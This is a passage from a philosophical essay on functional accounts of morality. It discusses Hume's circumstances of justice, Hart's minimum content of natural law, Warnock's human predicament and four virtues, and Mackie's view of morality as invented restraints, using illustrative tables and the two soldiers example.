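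Many commentators think this leaves Hume with inconsistent commitments. Sayre-McCord mentions Marcia Baron's view that Hume was passing on a noble lie, and David Gauthier's suspicion that he saw the error and hid it, though Sayre-McCord himself defends Hume as consistent. Whoever is right, the difficulty matters for the functional account, because the usefulness of a practice can explain why people want it to exist and approve of it without explaining what moves a good person to follow it when doing so does no good.

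### Testing justice by removing its conditions

Hume approached justice differently in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). In its third section, *Of Justice*, he argues that public usefulness is the only source of justice's merit. To show this, he imagines various changes to the human situation and asks whether justice would still be useful.

Hume first imagines that nature gives everyone, without any work, more than the greediest person could want. Nobody would then divide up goods or call anything "mine", because anyone who lost something could take another just as good. He concludes that "the cautious, jealous virtue of justice" would never have occurred to anyone. As evidence he points to air, which people use freely without wronging anyone, and cites a passage in Genesis for places where people owned water, which was scarce, but not land, which was plentiful.

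This is good evidence that property depends on scarcity. The evidence is weaker for things that have no substitute, such as a particular house that two brothers both grew up in. It also doesn't show that usefulness is the only source of justice's merit. In a world where nobody suffered, there would be no occasion for compassion either, but that wouldn't show that compassion is good only because it is useful. Hume thinks usefulness explains only part of the merit of benevolence.

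His next supposition keeps scarcity but makes everyone care about others as much as about themselves. Nobody would need a promise from a neighbour who already wanted to help, or a boundary between their fields. Humanity would be one family, and Hume points out that real families come close to living this way. He adds that religious enthusiasts have often tried to hold goods in common, until their "returning or disguised selfishness" made them go back to private property. Marriage, which he also mentions, is a poor example because eighteenth-century British law mostly gave the husband control of his wife's goods rather than making them shared.

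The supposition makes it plausible that unlimited benevolence would remove much of the need for rules, but less clear that it would remove justice. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, distinguishes the conditions in which people need rules of justice, those in which such rules would emerge, and those in which the standard of justice applies. He is willing to grant Hume's view of how the rules emerged. But people might divide things justly because they had made the standard their own, without any rule or threat. Their society would then be just, so the standard would still apply to it. The same could be true of Hume's loving family. If one brother enjoys wine far more than the others and they happily let him drink nearly all of it, we can still ask whether that is fair.

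### Moderate scarcity and extreme want

Hume then supposes the opposite of plenty, a society so short of necessities that no amount of care or work can keep most people from dying or anyone from misery. He thinks the strict laws of justice would then lapse. After a shipwreck, nobody commits a crime by grabbing whatever will keep him afloat, whoever owned it before. People starving in a besieged city won't die out of respect for property. He reasons that the purpose of justice is to keep order in society, so if society is about to perish anyway, injustice can't make things worse.

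A small example shows when a rule of division is useful. Two people live off the same daily supply of food, and each wants 6 units and needs 5 to stay alive. Without a rule, the first to arrive takes up to 6 units and leaves the rest, while with a rule each takes at most half.

| Daily supply | No rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 and 6: both have all they want | 6 and 6: both have all they want |
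| 10 | 6 and 4: one dies | 5 and 5: both live |
| 3 | 3 and 0: both die | 1.5 and 1.5: both die |

With 12 units the rule changes nothing. With 10 it saves the second person's life by taking from the first person one unit that he wanted but didn't need. With 3 no division can save anyone. Moderate scarcity runs from 10 units to just under 12, where both can live but can't both have everything they want. From 11 upwards the second person survives even without the rule, which then only settles who goes a little short. Hume thought that people normally live in this middle range. He says that if nature's gifts were divided equally and people worked to improve them, everyone would have the necessities and even most of the comforts of life. But he opposed enforcing equality because he thought it would discourage work and require a tyrant to watch over everyone.

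The example also reveals a gap in his argument about extreme want. He is right that with 3 units a rule of division saves nobody. But he describes a society that can't keep "the greater number from perishing", so presumably a few could survive. For two people, that is more like a supply of 6, which is enough for one of them. If they fight over it and spill 2 units, neither has enough, whereas if they draw lots, one of them certainly lives and each has an even chance. A rule is therefore useful here, but it has no way to make the loser accept the result, when he has nothing left to lose by fighting.

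Hubin (1989), in *Scarcity and the Demands of Justice*, objects that Hume and the political philosopher John Rawls confined their principles to moderate scarcity, when extreme scarcity needs consideration too. Barbosa (2022), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic as a Severe Scarcity Condition*, quotes Hubin's definition of severe scarcity, which is that no distribution gives everyone a minimally acceptable share. In the example, any supply below 10 is severely scarce. Hubin's objection is strong when the supply is 6 and much weaker when it is 3.

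Barbosa thinks justice in absolute scarcity is necessary but impossible, whereas Hume claims it is useless. Barbosa's view fits the case of the two people with 6 units better. He applies it to Brazil during the pandemic, where officials set up a form for reporting people who jumped the vaccine queue, and rich patients escaped collapsing hospitals in air ambulances. He says people find such conduct more villainous when the shortage is severe. If so, they think justice still applies. But Hume could reply that Brazil was severely short of vaccines and hospital beds but not of everything, and that its society was in no danger of dissolving.

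Hume also concedes, as his critics sometimes fail to notice, that humanity still limits what people may do in extreme want. He says they may provide for themselves by any means "which prudence can dictate, or humanity permit". He imagines hungry people without any magistrate dividing the bread equally, by force if necessary, and asks whether anyone would call that criminal. In a famine, the owner seems to lose his exclusive right to his bread, but the idea of a fair share survives.

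### Among ruffians

In the last of the four suppositions, a virtuous man finds himself among ruffians, far from any law. They rob each other with no thought for the future and are heading for destruction. Hume says the man can only arm himself, no matter who owns the sword, and protect himself, because justice has no use where nobody else practises it. Hobbes had made much the same point about a man who keeps his promises where others don't.

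In *Hume's Account of the Scope of Justice*, Cruise reads Hume as holding that obligations of justice are reciprocal, so they bind people to follow a convention's rules only when the other participants follow them too. Other obligations don't have this condition. For example, someone who passes a drowning child in a shallow pond has to wade in, whatever other people do.

This explains why the man owes the ruffians no respect for their property, but it doesn't show that he may take a sword from another of their victims. Hume says that the man need not be concerned about people "who no longer merit his care and attention", but a fellow victim has done nothing to forfeit that care. The case shows that justice depends on some degree of mutual compliance, but it leaves open what the man owes to the innocent.

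Hume also says that we would owe gentle treatment, but not justice, to rational creatures too weak to resist us. This may sound like the mutual-advantage version of the functional account, though Hope (2010) argues, against Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum, that Hume doesn't include mutual advantage in the circumstances of justice.

### Virtues that need no convention

Hume calls virtues that depend on convention "artificial." The contents list in Project Gutenberg's *Treatise of Human Nature* includes promises, government, allegiance, the laws of nations, and chastity and modesty alongside justice. Goodness and benevolence come in the next part, on the natural virtues. A parent who feeds a hungry child does good whether or not other parents do the same, but returning money to a miser does good only because it is part of a general practice.

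Hume says that in a world of superabundance, every social virtue apart from justice "would flourish, and receive tenfold encrease". If morality as a whole existed to deal with scarcity, it should disappear in such a world along with property, but Hume expected people there to be kinder.

Some critics think that Hume's explanation covers even less than the artificial virtues. Cruise quotes complaints from Barry Stroud and Don Garrett that Hume's justice is almost entirely about property, which would leave out promises, obedience to law and restraint from violence. Saying that people own themselves wouldn't help, because Hume's property rights apply only to external goods. Cruise replies that Hume calls promise-keeping one of the fundamental rules of justice, and argues that Hume's justice includes any convention that solves a collective problem in the right way. Cruise admits that the textual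 evidence is mixed, and he relies partly on charity in choosing the more plausible view. If he is right, Hume's explanation extends well beyond possessions, but still not to kindness.

The boundary between natural and artificial virtues may also be less stable than it looks. Botros, in *Hume, Justice and Sympathy*, discusses Taylor's claim that the convention of justice, once established, reshapes the natural virtues. Botros thinks the claim fails because of contradictions in Hume's account of those virtues. The claim is still partly true, because a generous gift must come from what the giver owns. That kind of generosity presupposes property, though pulling a sleeping stranger out of the way of horses does not.

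## Warnock's human predicament and the object of morality

Hume used scarcity and confined generosity to explain only the virtues that need a convention. Two Oxford philosophers later applied the idea more broadly. H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, used it to explain why all societies have some of the same legal and moral rules. Ten years later Warnock used it to explain moral evaluation as a whole.

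Hart's version is in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He asked how much of natural law theory a modern reader could accept. Natural law theorists held that reason can discover principles that human laws must respect, and they usually had an ambitious view of the proper end of human life. Hart assumes only that most people want to go on living. He says that anyone who asks how people should live together has to take this for granted, because the question is about arrangements for continued life. Given this aim, he argues, five obvious facts give people reasons to have certain rules.

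People are vulnerable and sometimes attack each other. Without rules against violence, their other rules would have little point. Hart notes that some animals have shells that protect them from almost any attack by their own species, and that others have no means of attacking. If humans stopped being vulnerable to each other, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. But invulnerable creatures that still had to eat would presumably need rules about food.

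People are also roughly equal. Even the strongest have to sleep, so nobody can dominate the others for long without help, and everyone has a reason to accept a compromise. Giants who hardly needed to rest might gain more by aggression than by compromise. Hart thinks relations between states show the effects of inequality, since for centuries some states were too strong for anyone to organise sanctions against them.

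Hart's third fact is limited altruism. Angels would never be tempted to harm anyone and so wouldn't need rules against it, while devils who wanted to destroy others even if they harmed themselves couldn't keep such rules. Humans are somewhere in between. Resources are limited too. Farmers need to keep other people off their crops and stored food, so every society needs some form of property, though not necessarily individual property. Humans who could get food from the air, like plants, might not need property. And because people divide their work and can't always exchange things on the spot, they need promises.

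Lastly, people have limited understanding and strength of will. Most can see that the rules benefit them, but everyone is sometimes tempted to break them. Hart thinks the main purpose of sanctions is to reassure people who would obey willingly that they won't lose out to those who wouldn't. He says reason demands "voluntary co-operation in a coercive system".

Hart distinguishes these reasons from causes. Psychologists might discover that a society can keep up a moral code only if parents feed their infants in a certain way. That would help explain why the code exists, but it wouldn't be anybody's reason for having it. The five facts give people reasons, though only for a minimum of rules. Because Hart's argument covers law and morality together, it doesn't explain what morality contributes that law can't.

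### Why things go badly

In *The Object of Morality*, Warnock asked what morality is for, and how best to understand it as a means to that end, rather than analysing moral terms. Urmson, reviewing the book in The Spectator (1971), wrote that such analysis bored Warnock, who thought it yielded little. Urmson added that Warnock claimed no originality for his description of the human predicament.

Warnock made this predicament the subject of his second chapter. He thinks things are liable to go badly for people even without unusual bad luck, because their resources, information, intelligence, rationality and sympathies are all limited. For example, villagers might fall ill from drinking dirty river water because they have no other water, because they don't know that it's dirty, or because they can't work out how to clean it. They might also know that it's dirty and how to clean it, and drink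 it anyway. Or the river might be dirty because the owners of a tannery upstream don't care what happens to the village.

Warnock thinks limited sympathy matters most. This isn't obvious, since ignorance about disease has probably killed more people than indifference has, and doctors who bled their patients for fevers often cared about them a great deal. But his view seems more plausible if we imagine relaxing some of the limits while the others stay the same. If the tanners become richer, better informed and cleverer, they can build a bigger tannery and hide the waste more skilfully. Making them more rational won't help the villagers either, if the tanners have no reason of their own to care about the river. If they come to care about the village, they will want to use their money and knowledge to help it, though they might still fail.

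This is a good argument for treating limited sympathy differently from the other limits, though not for thinking that limited sympathy causes the most harm. People already want more resources and better information for their own purposes, but they have much less motive to care about strangers.

Hart, by contrast, wrote that approximate equality, more than any other fact, makes it obvious that people need a system of mutual forbearance. Rough equality isn't one of Warnock's five limits. On Hart's reasoning, the tanners should hold back because the villagers could come upstream at night and burn the tannery down. For Warnock, the problem is that the villagers are ill, which would be just as bad if they were too weak to do anything about it.

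### Why knowledge, organisation and coercion are not enough

Warnock considers how people could ease the predicament by learning more, organising themselves better or forcing each other to behave. He doesn't deny that all of these help, but he argues that they aren't enough unless people also have good dispositions.

Knowledge and organisation are useful for almost any purpose. A well-organised gang that knows when the shopkeepers go to the bank is more dangerous than a disorganised one. Coercion looks more promising because it can stop people from doing harm whatever they feel about their victims, but it depends on some people doing their job properly without being forced to. If police officers care only about themselves, they will take bribes from the gang, and any officers who watch them will need watching too.

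Hart makes much the same point when he says that a society can't coerce the unwilling unless enough people cooperate voluntarily. But those people might cooperate out of self-interest, habit or a wish to do what everyone else does, so the need for voluntary cooperation doesn't prove that anyone has to be morally good. Warnock's case is strongest where nobody is watching and self-interest favours cheating.

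Jamieson, in a textbook chapter on ethics and the environment, says that moral systems reward some behaviour and informally punish other behaviour, so they can complement or replace direct control by people in power. This is true, but neighbours, like the police, can't punish someone for a theft they don't know about. Warnock needs people who wouldn't steal even if they could do it secretly.

### Four virtues

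For Warnock, moral virtues are dispositions that counteract the limits of people's sympathies. He excludes industriousness, courage and self-control, though they help people to live better, because they make it possible to improve people's lives but don't themselves tend to do so. A burglar, for example, may work hard, keep calm on a high roof and stay sober the night before a job, and these qualities make him better at burglary.

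Warnock's exclusion of courage from the moral virtues follows from his theory, but it conflicts with a long tradition that treats courage as one of the chief virtues. A defender could say that people admire courage for its own sake and admire it morally only when it serves a good purpose. The other virtues also often depend on courage. Someone who wants to testify honestly against a gang won't manage it if he is a coward. Warnock can accept this, since his claim that courage isn't a *moral* virtue doesn't imply that people can do without it.

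Warnock derives his four moral virtues by asking what people with limited sympathies tend to do to each other. First, they hurt people who are in their way. If a man wants a field and cares nothing for the family that farms it, fear may be all that stops him from driving them off. Non-maleficence, the disposition not to harm others, counteracts this tendency.

People also favour themselves and those close to them. A foreman who never hurts anyone may still give all the easy work to his cousins. Fairness, which Warnock also calls justice, counteracts this tendency. It needs a separate place on Warnock's list of virtues because the foreman could be harmless and generous but still unfair.

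Even people who are harmless and fair can leave each other without help. Someone who walks past a traveller with a broken leg hasn't harmed him, and if they walk past everyone alike, they haven't been unfair either. So people need beneficence, a readiness to help those they have no particular affection for.

The last of the four virtues is non-deception. People who care little about others are tempted to use them by giving them false beliefs, often without needing violence. The damage also goes beyond the people who are deceived. Suppose a traveller at a fork asks a local which road is safe. If locals tell the truth nine times in ten, he picks the safe road nine times in ten by following their advice. If they tell it only half the time, he might as well toss a coin, and even the honest locals can't help him because he has no reason to believe them. Moonan said that Warnock really needs a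 disposition not to undermine trust here, rather than non-deception. The example supports him, though deception is the most obvious way of undermining trust.

Each virtue corresponds to a principle. A person who has the virtue of fairness regulates his conduct by a principle of fairness, and a moral reason for or against an act is a consideration that tends to show that the act conforms to or conflicts with such a principle. Moonan objected that this turns threats into moral reasons, since threats can make people conform. But he seems to have taken "establish" in Warnock's definition to mean "bring about" rather than "show". A threat can make someone act fairly, but it doesn't show that the act is fair.

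Warnock rejects act-utilitarianism, on which the single principle is to do whatever makes the predicament least bad. He draws on an argument by the legal philosopher D. H. Hodgson. Suppose everyone always does what will have the best results, and everyone knows this. If a neighbour promises to help a farmer with the harvest, the farmer can expect him to come only if coming will have the best results. But much of the good the neighbour would do by coming depends on whether the farmer has relied on him and hired nobody else. The promise gives neither of them a new reason to rely on the other, so it achieves nothing.

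Warnock also rejects rule-utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best results. His four principles are independent, and he accepts that they may conflict in ways that have no solution. A doctor might be unable to tell a dying man the truth without making his last week miserable. Always choosing whatever would do more to improve the predicament would in effect replace the four principles with one.

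### Beyond justice

Warnock extends Hume's explanation by adding limits other than scarcity and by applying it to virtues that Hume thought needed no convention. Hume expected kindness to increase tenfold if nature supplied everything people wanted. Warnock could agree and still say that kindness serves a purpose in the actual world, where affection doesn't reach everyone who needs help. He could add that people could be lonely or cruel even in a world of plenty.

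But Hume's benevolence is not quite the same as Warnock's beneficence. Hume's benevolence includes a mother's love for her child. On Warnock's account, that love is usually not a moral virtue, because it is one of the narrow sympathies that virtues have to counteract. She shows beneficence when she helps somebody else's child, as does a parent who looks after a child without loving it. Warnock's theory therefore covers kindness only where natural affection is absent. This makes it more plausible that kindness has the same function as justice, but only because it leaves out the kindness Hume thought most natural.

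### Cookery books and conditioning

Moonan's complaint that cookery books also improve the human predicament is fair if Warnock's formula is taken on its own. Warnock has a better answer in his list of virtues, because cookery books don't make people care about strangers. Novels are a harder case. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) made many of its readers in the northern United States care about slaves they had never met. Warnock could say that such a novel, like a school, is a way of teaching moral dispositions and not a rival to them. If so, morality doesn't have to be the only thing that widens sympathies, but Warnock then has to identify it by the kind of disposition it involves as well as by its purpose.

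Moonan also argued that if the aim is to "expand our sympathies", behavioural conditioning would work better than morality. Some of the upbringing that Protagoras described is conditioning, and perhaps better methods could make most people fonder of strangers. But sympathy isn't exactly what Warnock's virtues provide. A juror can be fair to a defendant she can't stand without expanding her sympathies. Someone would also have to decide what people should be conditioned to feel, and towards whom, and the rest of society would want that person to be fair and honest.

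Moonan also asked whether sympathies sometimes need narrowing, as when people feel sorry for dogs that someone has shot to stop them savaging children. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that more sympathy is always better. Warnock could reply that the dogs' sympathisers have forgotten the children and need more sympathy for them. That reply works here but probably not in every case. A judge who thinks of everyone involved may still be too upset by a prisoner's tears to reach a sensible verdict. A better view is that morality reduces the damage that limited sympathies do, whether or not it widens them.

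### Whether betterment is already a moral idea

Warnock presents the predicament as a fact about human life and explains moral evaluation as a way of making it less bad. Moonan objected that words such as "betterment" and "going badly" are already evaluative. If Warnock relies on them, he is closer than he admits to the non-descriptivists he had dismissed, who think that moral judgments do more than describe facts.

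The best reply is that a judgment can be evaluative without being moral. A vet who says a horse is in a bad way isn't making a moral judgment, and people who disagree about nearly everything in ethics can agree with her. Hart points out that when people use concepts such as danger, harm, need and disease, they are already appraising things by how they affect survival. These concepts are part of how people describe the world, and using them doesn't require a theory of morality. So Warnock can explain morality by how badly things go for people without assuming any morality.

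This reply is less successful when one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose a dam would save three villages from drought but flood a fourth. Everyone can agree that drought is bad for the three villages and flooding is bad for the fourth. But to say whether the dam makes the human predicament better overall, they have to decide how to weigh the villages against each other, and that looks like a question about fairness. Warnock can't fully explain fairness by its contribution to betterment if people need an idea of fairness to recognise betterment.

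Moonan also noted that Warnock, near the end of the book, admits that someone could judge betterment to be wrong or futile. A religious ascetic, for example, might think that suffering is good for the soul. Moonan took this to refute the whole theory. But a doctor can admit that some patients don't want to get well without changing her mind about what medicine is for. Warnock's admission does show that knowing the purpose of morality may not give everyone a reason to share it.

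### Opting out

R. M. Hare, the best-known non-descriptivist in Oxford, had already raised a related problem in 1968, in a review of Warnock's earlier book *Contemporary Moral Philosophy*. *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?* quotes this review, and in it Mary Midgley tries to settle the dispute over what makes a principle moral. Hare thought that a man's moral principles are simply the universal principles he acts on. Philippa Foot had replied that not treading on the lines between paving stones wouldn't be a moral principle, even if someone always followed it and expected others to. Warnock agreed with Foot, and argued that the most important mark of a moral view is probably its subject, which is human happiness, interests, needs or wants. He thought people feel a special respect for certain principles, and demand that others follow them, because they believe these principles deeply affect happiness.

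Hare objected that defining morality by its content allows people to opt out of it. Philosophers could say that anyone who rejects that content can't be making a moral judgement, but people might then reply that they don't believe in making moral judgements, and go on asking how they ought to live.

Midgley answers that these would be very odd passers-by if they really meant that they didn't believe in judging how actions affect human happiness. She thinks they sound more like people who object to conventional judgements. In her view, "moral" is "simply the superlative of serious", and a serious matter is one that affects something central to a person's purposes. Human nature limits what can be central. Total solitude or destitution is serious for anybody, unless there is a special explanation, such as that the person talks with God or prefers the company of seagulls. Because humans are social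 and vulnerable, other people's happiness will always be a large part of what matters to them. She thinks this removes Hare's worry that people might want to invent entirely new values.

Midgley is right that dropping the word "moral" doesn't get rid of the question. She observes that even Nietzsche went on arguing about how people should live. But she only partly defends Warnock. He thought someone could recognise what is morally right and still think himself justified in not doing it, because he considers something else more important. Midgley thinks a morality that holds only a minor position has lost its point. She also counts a musician's choice between his work and his family as a moral problem, since it concerns what matters most in his life. If she is right, morality has purposes beyond making up for limited sympathies.

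Warnock's own theory suggests a simpler answer. The passers-by can refuse to call anything moral, but they still have to live with other people and will want their neighbours not to rob or deceive them, so as a group they still need what morality provides. This doesn't answer an individual passer-by who wants everyone else to be honest while he cheats, but he isn't objecting to Warnock's definition. He takes the same position as Hobbes's Foole, and defining morality by its form wouldn't answer him either.

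### Promises

Warnock tries to explain the obligation to keep a promise by the principle of non-deception. In his view, a promise is a kind of prediction about what the speaker will do, which is true if he does it and false if he doesn't. Moonan asked whether people also have a duty to make other true statements, for example by proving a theorem every day. This objection is not quite fair, since the duty is to avoid misleading someone, not to increase the number of truths, but there is still something wrong with Warnock's explanation.

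Suppose a woman lends her neighbour seed in spring because he promises to help with her harvest. He means it at the time, but in August he changes his mind and tells her so at once. If he then stays at home, he has broken his promise, even though he hasn't lied to her and she now has a true belief about what he will do. If he had only predicted that he would be free in August and turned out to be busy, she might be disappointed, but he wouldn't have wronged her. She can also release him from his promise, which would make no sense if his only duty were to have spoken truly.

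Don Locke, in *The Object of Morality, and the Obligation to Keep a Promise*, accepts Warnock's theory as far as it goes, but argues that Warnock concentrates on the predicament of the individual and so ignores the social, interpersonal side of much of morality. For example, if a man promises to help his neighbour with her harvest, his duty depends on what has passed between them, and she has a claim on him that other villagers don't have, even if they need help more.

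Warnock could reply that breaking even a sincere promise damages the trust that non-deception was supposed to protect. This explains why people want promises to be kept, but not why the neighbour owes the duty to the woman in particular. Hart explains this better. He treats promising as a procedure that people with limited altruism need to bind themselves and rely on each other's future help. By using it, the neighbour gives the woman a right to his help. The practice still exists because of the human predicament, so a functional account can include it, but only by adding a social convention like the one Hume described.

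## Mackie's invented restraints on conduct

Mackie accepted most of Warnock's account of the human predicament, but he didn't think there were objective moral truths. His book *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the sentence "There are no objective values." An objective value, in his sense, gives people a reason to act whatever they want. If there were such values, a man who cared nothing for his neighbours would still have a reason not to foul their well, and he would be wrong about the world if he denied it. Mackie thinks that people ordinarily assume such values exist when they make moral judgements, and that they are mistaken.

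The second part of the book is nevertheless about what morality should contain. Berker (2019) points out in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that it starts from the claim that "morality is not to be discovered but to be made". Morality can be made in this sense without anyone having deliberately designed it. Brandon compares it in *The Anthropocentricity of Ethical Norms as an Argument for Subjectivism* to languages such as English and Ojibwa, which nobody sat down to invent or found in nature. Mackie himself was inclined to think that some kind of natural evolution had produced morality.

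### Two senses of morality

In the broad sense, a person's morality is whatever principles he allows in the end to decide what he does. In the narrow sense, it is a system of constraints "whose central task is to protect the interests of persons other than the agent". He experiences these constraints as checks on his natural inclinations. (The quotation site Quotewise reproduces both definitions.)

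Midgley's musician, who has to choose between his work and his family, shows how the narrow and broad senses of morality differ. In the narrow sense, his family's needs are moral considerations but his love of music isn't. He could admit that he morally ought to stay at home, and go on tour anyway because music matters more to him. In the broad sense, whatever principle he finally acts on is part of his morality. Mackie can agree with Midgley that the whole choice is a moral problem in the broad sense, because he offers the functional account only for the narrow sense.

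Defining morality this way makes the account nearly a truism, since a system whose task is to protect other people obviously has that function. But Mackie also explains why people need such a system, and that explanation could be false. If people got along well by following their inclinations, narrow morality would be pointless.

### What Mackie takes from the four

Mackie thinks Protagoras, Hobbes, Hume and Warnock broadly agree that the problem morality exists to solve comes from limited resources and limited sympathies. This is accurate for Hume on justice but fits Protagoras's myth and Hobbes's view of glory less well.

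Mackie also departs from each of them. In Protagoras's story, Zeus sends people justice and respect, whereas Mackie thinks people have to make their own morality. Hobbes relied mainly on fear of a sovereign. H. L. A. Hart, reviewing Mackie's book in The New York Review of Books in March 1978, thought it adapted the main idea of Hobbes's political theory to morals. On Hart's reading, people need a sovereign to protect them from violence and deception and to make them respect promises, property and fair dealing, but they also need an internal counterpart, a sense of obligation that supports the same restraints.

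Mackie extends Hume's explanation of the artificial virtues to all of morality in the narrow sense. *Reinventing Ethics* (Ridge 2020) quotes a later book on Hume in which Mackie made a similar extension. He thought Hume was right about the duty of allegiance to a government, and that the same holds for all of morality. In his view, people are more likely to get morality's benefits without its disadvantages if they see through its claim to objective authority.

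Mackie disagreed with Warnock about courage as well as moral truth. Warnock had left courage off his list of moral virtues because burglars can use it too. According to *Error and Ignorance in Ethics*, Mackie thought any rational morality would have a place for it. His best-known example, about soldiers tempted to run away, suggests one reason.

### The two soldiers

Two soldiers hold neighbouring posts as the enemy approaches, and each must decide whether to stay or run. If both stay, they have a good chance of surviving. If both run, the enemy breaks through and may well catch or kill them. If only one runs, he has a very good chance of getting away while the other holds the enemy off and probably dies. Somewhat Abnormal's blog post *The Moral Game* (2011) retells the case with different names.

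With invented figures, one soldier's chance of survival might look like this:

| | The other stays | The other runs |
|---|---|---|
| He stays | 70% | 10% |
| He runs | 90% | 40% |

If he thinks only about survival, he should run, because running raises his chance of surviving from 70% to 90% if the other man stays, and from 10% to 40% if the other man runs. The other man reasons the same way, so they both run. Neither has miscalculated, but each has a 40% chance, when each would have had 70% if both had stayed.

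Like the households at the spring, the soldiers face a prisoner's dilemma. The households could solve theirs by counting on many more summers together. That won't work for the soldiers, because one who runs alone will probably never see the other again and so has no future cooperation to lose.

Military discipline can change the choice. Suppose the army catches and shoots half of the deserters who survive the battle. A soldier who runs alone now has a 45% chance of living, compared with 70% if he stays. But if the other man runs, he still does better by running too (20% against 10%). So what he should do depends on how likely he thinks the other man is to stay. If that chance is *p*, staying gives him a 10 + 60*p* per cent chance of living and running gives him 20 + 25*p* per cent. Staying is better if *p* is above 2/7. The army would have to shoot more than three quarters of the surviving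 deserters to make staying better whatever the other man did.

The threat of execution is also useless if the officers who would carry it out have fled. Honour doesn't have this weakness. Suppose a soldier minds the disgrace of running as much as a drop of 40 percentage points in his chance of survival. Running is then worth 50 to him if the other man stays and nothing if the other man runs too, so he stays in either case. Two soldiers like this each have a 70% chance of surviving, compared with 40% for two who care only about survival.

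An honourable soldier whose comrade has no honour is much worse off, because he stays alone and probably dies. Each man therefore has a selfish reason to want the other to be honourable, and to accept being honourable himself if that is what it takes. Nobody can acquire a sense of honour on the spot, so an army has to instil it long before the battle.

The soldiers could also agree to stay but, like the households, they would need some way to bind themselves. They could chain themselves to their posts, and two men who cared only about surviving would have good reason to do this if each could see the other's chain. If both men reliably keep their word, a promise can hold them there instead. A disposition to keep promises is useful in more situations than a soldier's honour, because farmers and merchants need to rely on agreements too.

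### Dispositions without calculation

Honour helps the soldiers only because they don't work out whether acting on it is in their interest. A man who would stay at his post only after checking that it was in his interest would run like anyone else, and a comrade who knew this about him would have no more reason to stay than before. Morality works as a device only if people regard it as more than a device and others know that they do. Hart thought this was Mackie's greatest improvement on Hobbes.

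Hart adds that people can't switch their dispositions on and off to suit particular calculations, and that dispositions can distinguish between cases only so finely. A shopkeeper brought up not to cheat regular customers will probably find it hard to cheat a traveller she will never see again, even though honesty gains her nothing. This is how a practice that most people have selfish reasons to welcome comes to protect those who can't reward or punish anyone. But this protection is only a side effect, and it depends on upbringing being this imprecise. It isn't always, since many societies have taught people to be honest with their own kind and to cheat foreigners.

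The same reasoning gives Mackie a partial answer to Hobbes's Foole, who wants to keep his agreements except when he could gain by secretly breaking one. Most people can't train themselves to be trustworthy with such an exact exception. Successful swindlers suggest that some can, and Mackie never claims that being moral is in everyone's interest. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick worried that egoism and utilitarian morality both seem rational and may conflict. In *Sidgwick's Pessimism*, Mackie (1976) concludes that this worry was justified. Rewards and punishments would remove the conflict only if the universe were morally governed, and there isn't enough independent evidence that it is.

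One of Mackie's remarks doesn't fit well with this account of dispositions. Brandon quotes Mackie's suggestion that the best teachers of moral philosophy may be the outlaws and thieves described by John Locke, who treat keeping faith with each other as one of the "rules of convenience without which they cannot hang together". Brandon thinks that if outlaws can live with the truth about morality, so can everyone else.

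A thief who keeps faith with his gang only because it's convenient will presumably stop when it isn't. Real gangs know this and kill informers. That threat acts as something like Hobbes's sovereign, so gangs don't show that convenience is enough by itself. People who deny that there are objective values but still keep their promises, as many philosophers seem to, would be better evidence for Mackie's view. They probably keep them because they dislike letting people down, which requires no theory about the nature of values.

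### Fidelity and patriotism

In a passage that Ridge quotes, Mackie writes that morality "may well need to be in part remade". He is answering an objection he expects, that even if morality is a human product, people made it long ago and can leave it alone. According to the abstract of his book, Mackie thinks morality is basically the same at all times, but changes significantly as the human condition changes. His examples are fidelity, which he thinks is worth keeping, and patriotism, which may no longer be useful.

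The example of the two soldiers suggests why he might treat these virtues differently. Their honour saves them, but the enemy's soldiers face the same choice and have a tradition of honour too. If every soldier in both armies were ready to run, there might be no battle. Patriotism likewise solves a problem within a country by making its people willing to take risks for each other, but it also makes them more dangerous to other countries. That trade-off may have been good for a city defended by walls and spears, but it is much worse for countries that can destroy each other's cities within hours. Fidelity has less of this drawback, because people can keep agreements with foreigners as well as compatriots.

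A patriot could answer that countries still need people who will pay taxes honestly and defend them against invaders, and that a country whose citizens gave up patriotism first would be like the soldier who stays while the other runs. This seems right, so the functional account doesn't settle whether to give up patriotism. Under that account, the answer depends on whether patriotism still prevents more harm than it causes.

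Brandon suggests that some moral progress has come about in this way. When utilitarians criticised savage punishments, one of their arguments was that such punishments didn't work very well, even by standards everyone shared. People can therefore discover which restraints work without discovering any objective values.

Hart doubted that morality is as malleable as Mackie made it sound. He thought Mackie said too little about emotions such as guilt and indignation, which usually accompany moral judgements and help make them what they are. Someone who decides that patriotism is out of date may still feel ashamed when her country behaves badly, and no argument about the function of patriotism will quickly change that. Hart also thought Mackie assumed too readily that a cool-headed person could resolve any moral conflict by a sensible compromise. These objections are good reasons to expect moral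 change to be slow and painful, but they don't show that it is impossible. People who grew up with duelling felt it was shameful to refuse a challenge, and hardly anyone feels that now.

### Recommending a morality without objective values

Gilbert Harman joked that Mackie was almost like someone who proves that God doesn't exist and then considers whether He is wise and loving. The joke depends on reading Mackie, as most philosophers have, as thinking that all moral claims are untrue. On that reading, he needs some excuse for making so many moral claims in the rest of the book.

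Some commentators think Mackie wanted people to go on using moral language as a kind of make-believe. They point to the book's last page, where he calls the belief that values are objective a useful fiction. Ridge replies that Mackie was describing a mistake people already make, and wasn't proposing that they pretend. Others, including Jonas Olson, think he wanted people to keep their ordinary moral beliefs and ignore the theory outside philosophical discussion. But Mackie had said that ethics needed conceptual reform, which seems to conflict with keeping those beliefs as they are.

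Ridge, building on work by Victor Moberger, thinks that Mackie wanted to prune moral language, so that people would stop using moral words to claim objective authority but go on using them in ways that involve no error. He compares moral words to the word "luck". Some people wrongly believe that luck is a lasting property that makes a gambler likely to win his next bet. But people also call someone lucky just because he has done better than anyone could have predicted, and that is often true. Similarly, a judge at a sheepdog trial can say truly that one dog did better than another by the agreed standards, without believing that those standards are part of the universe.

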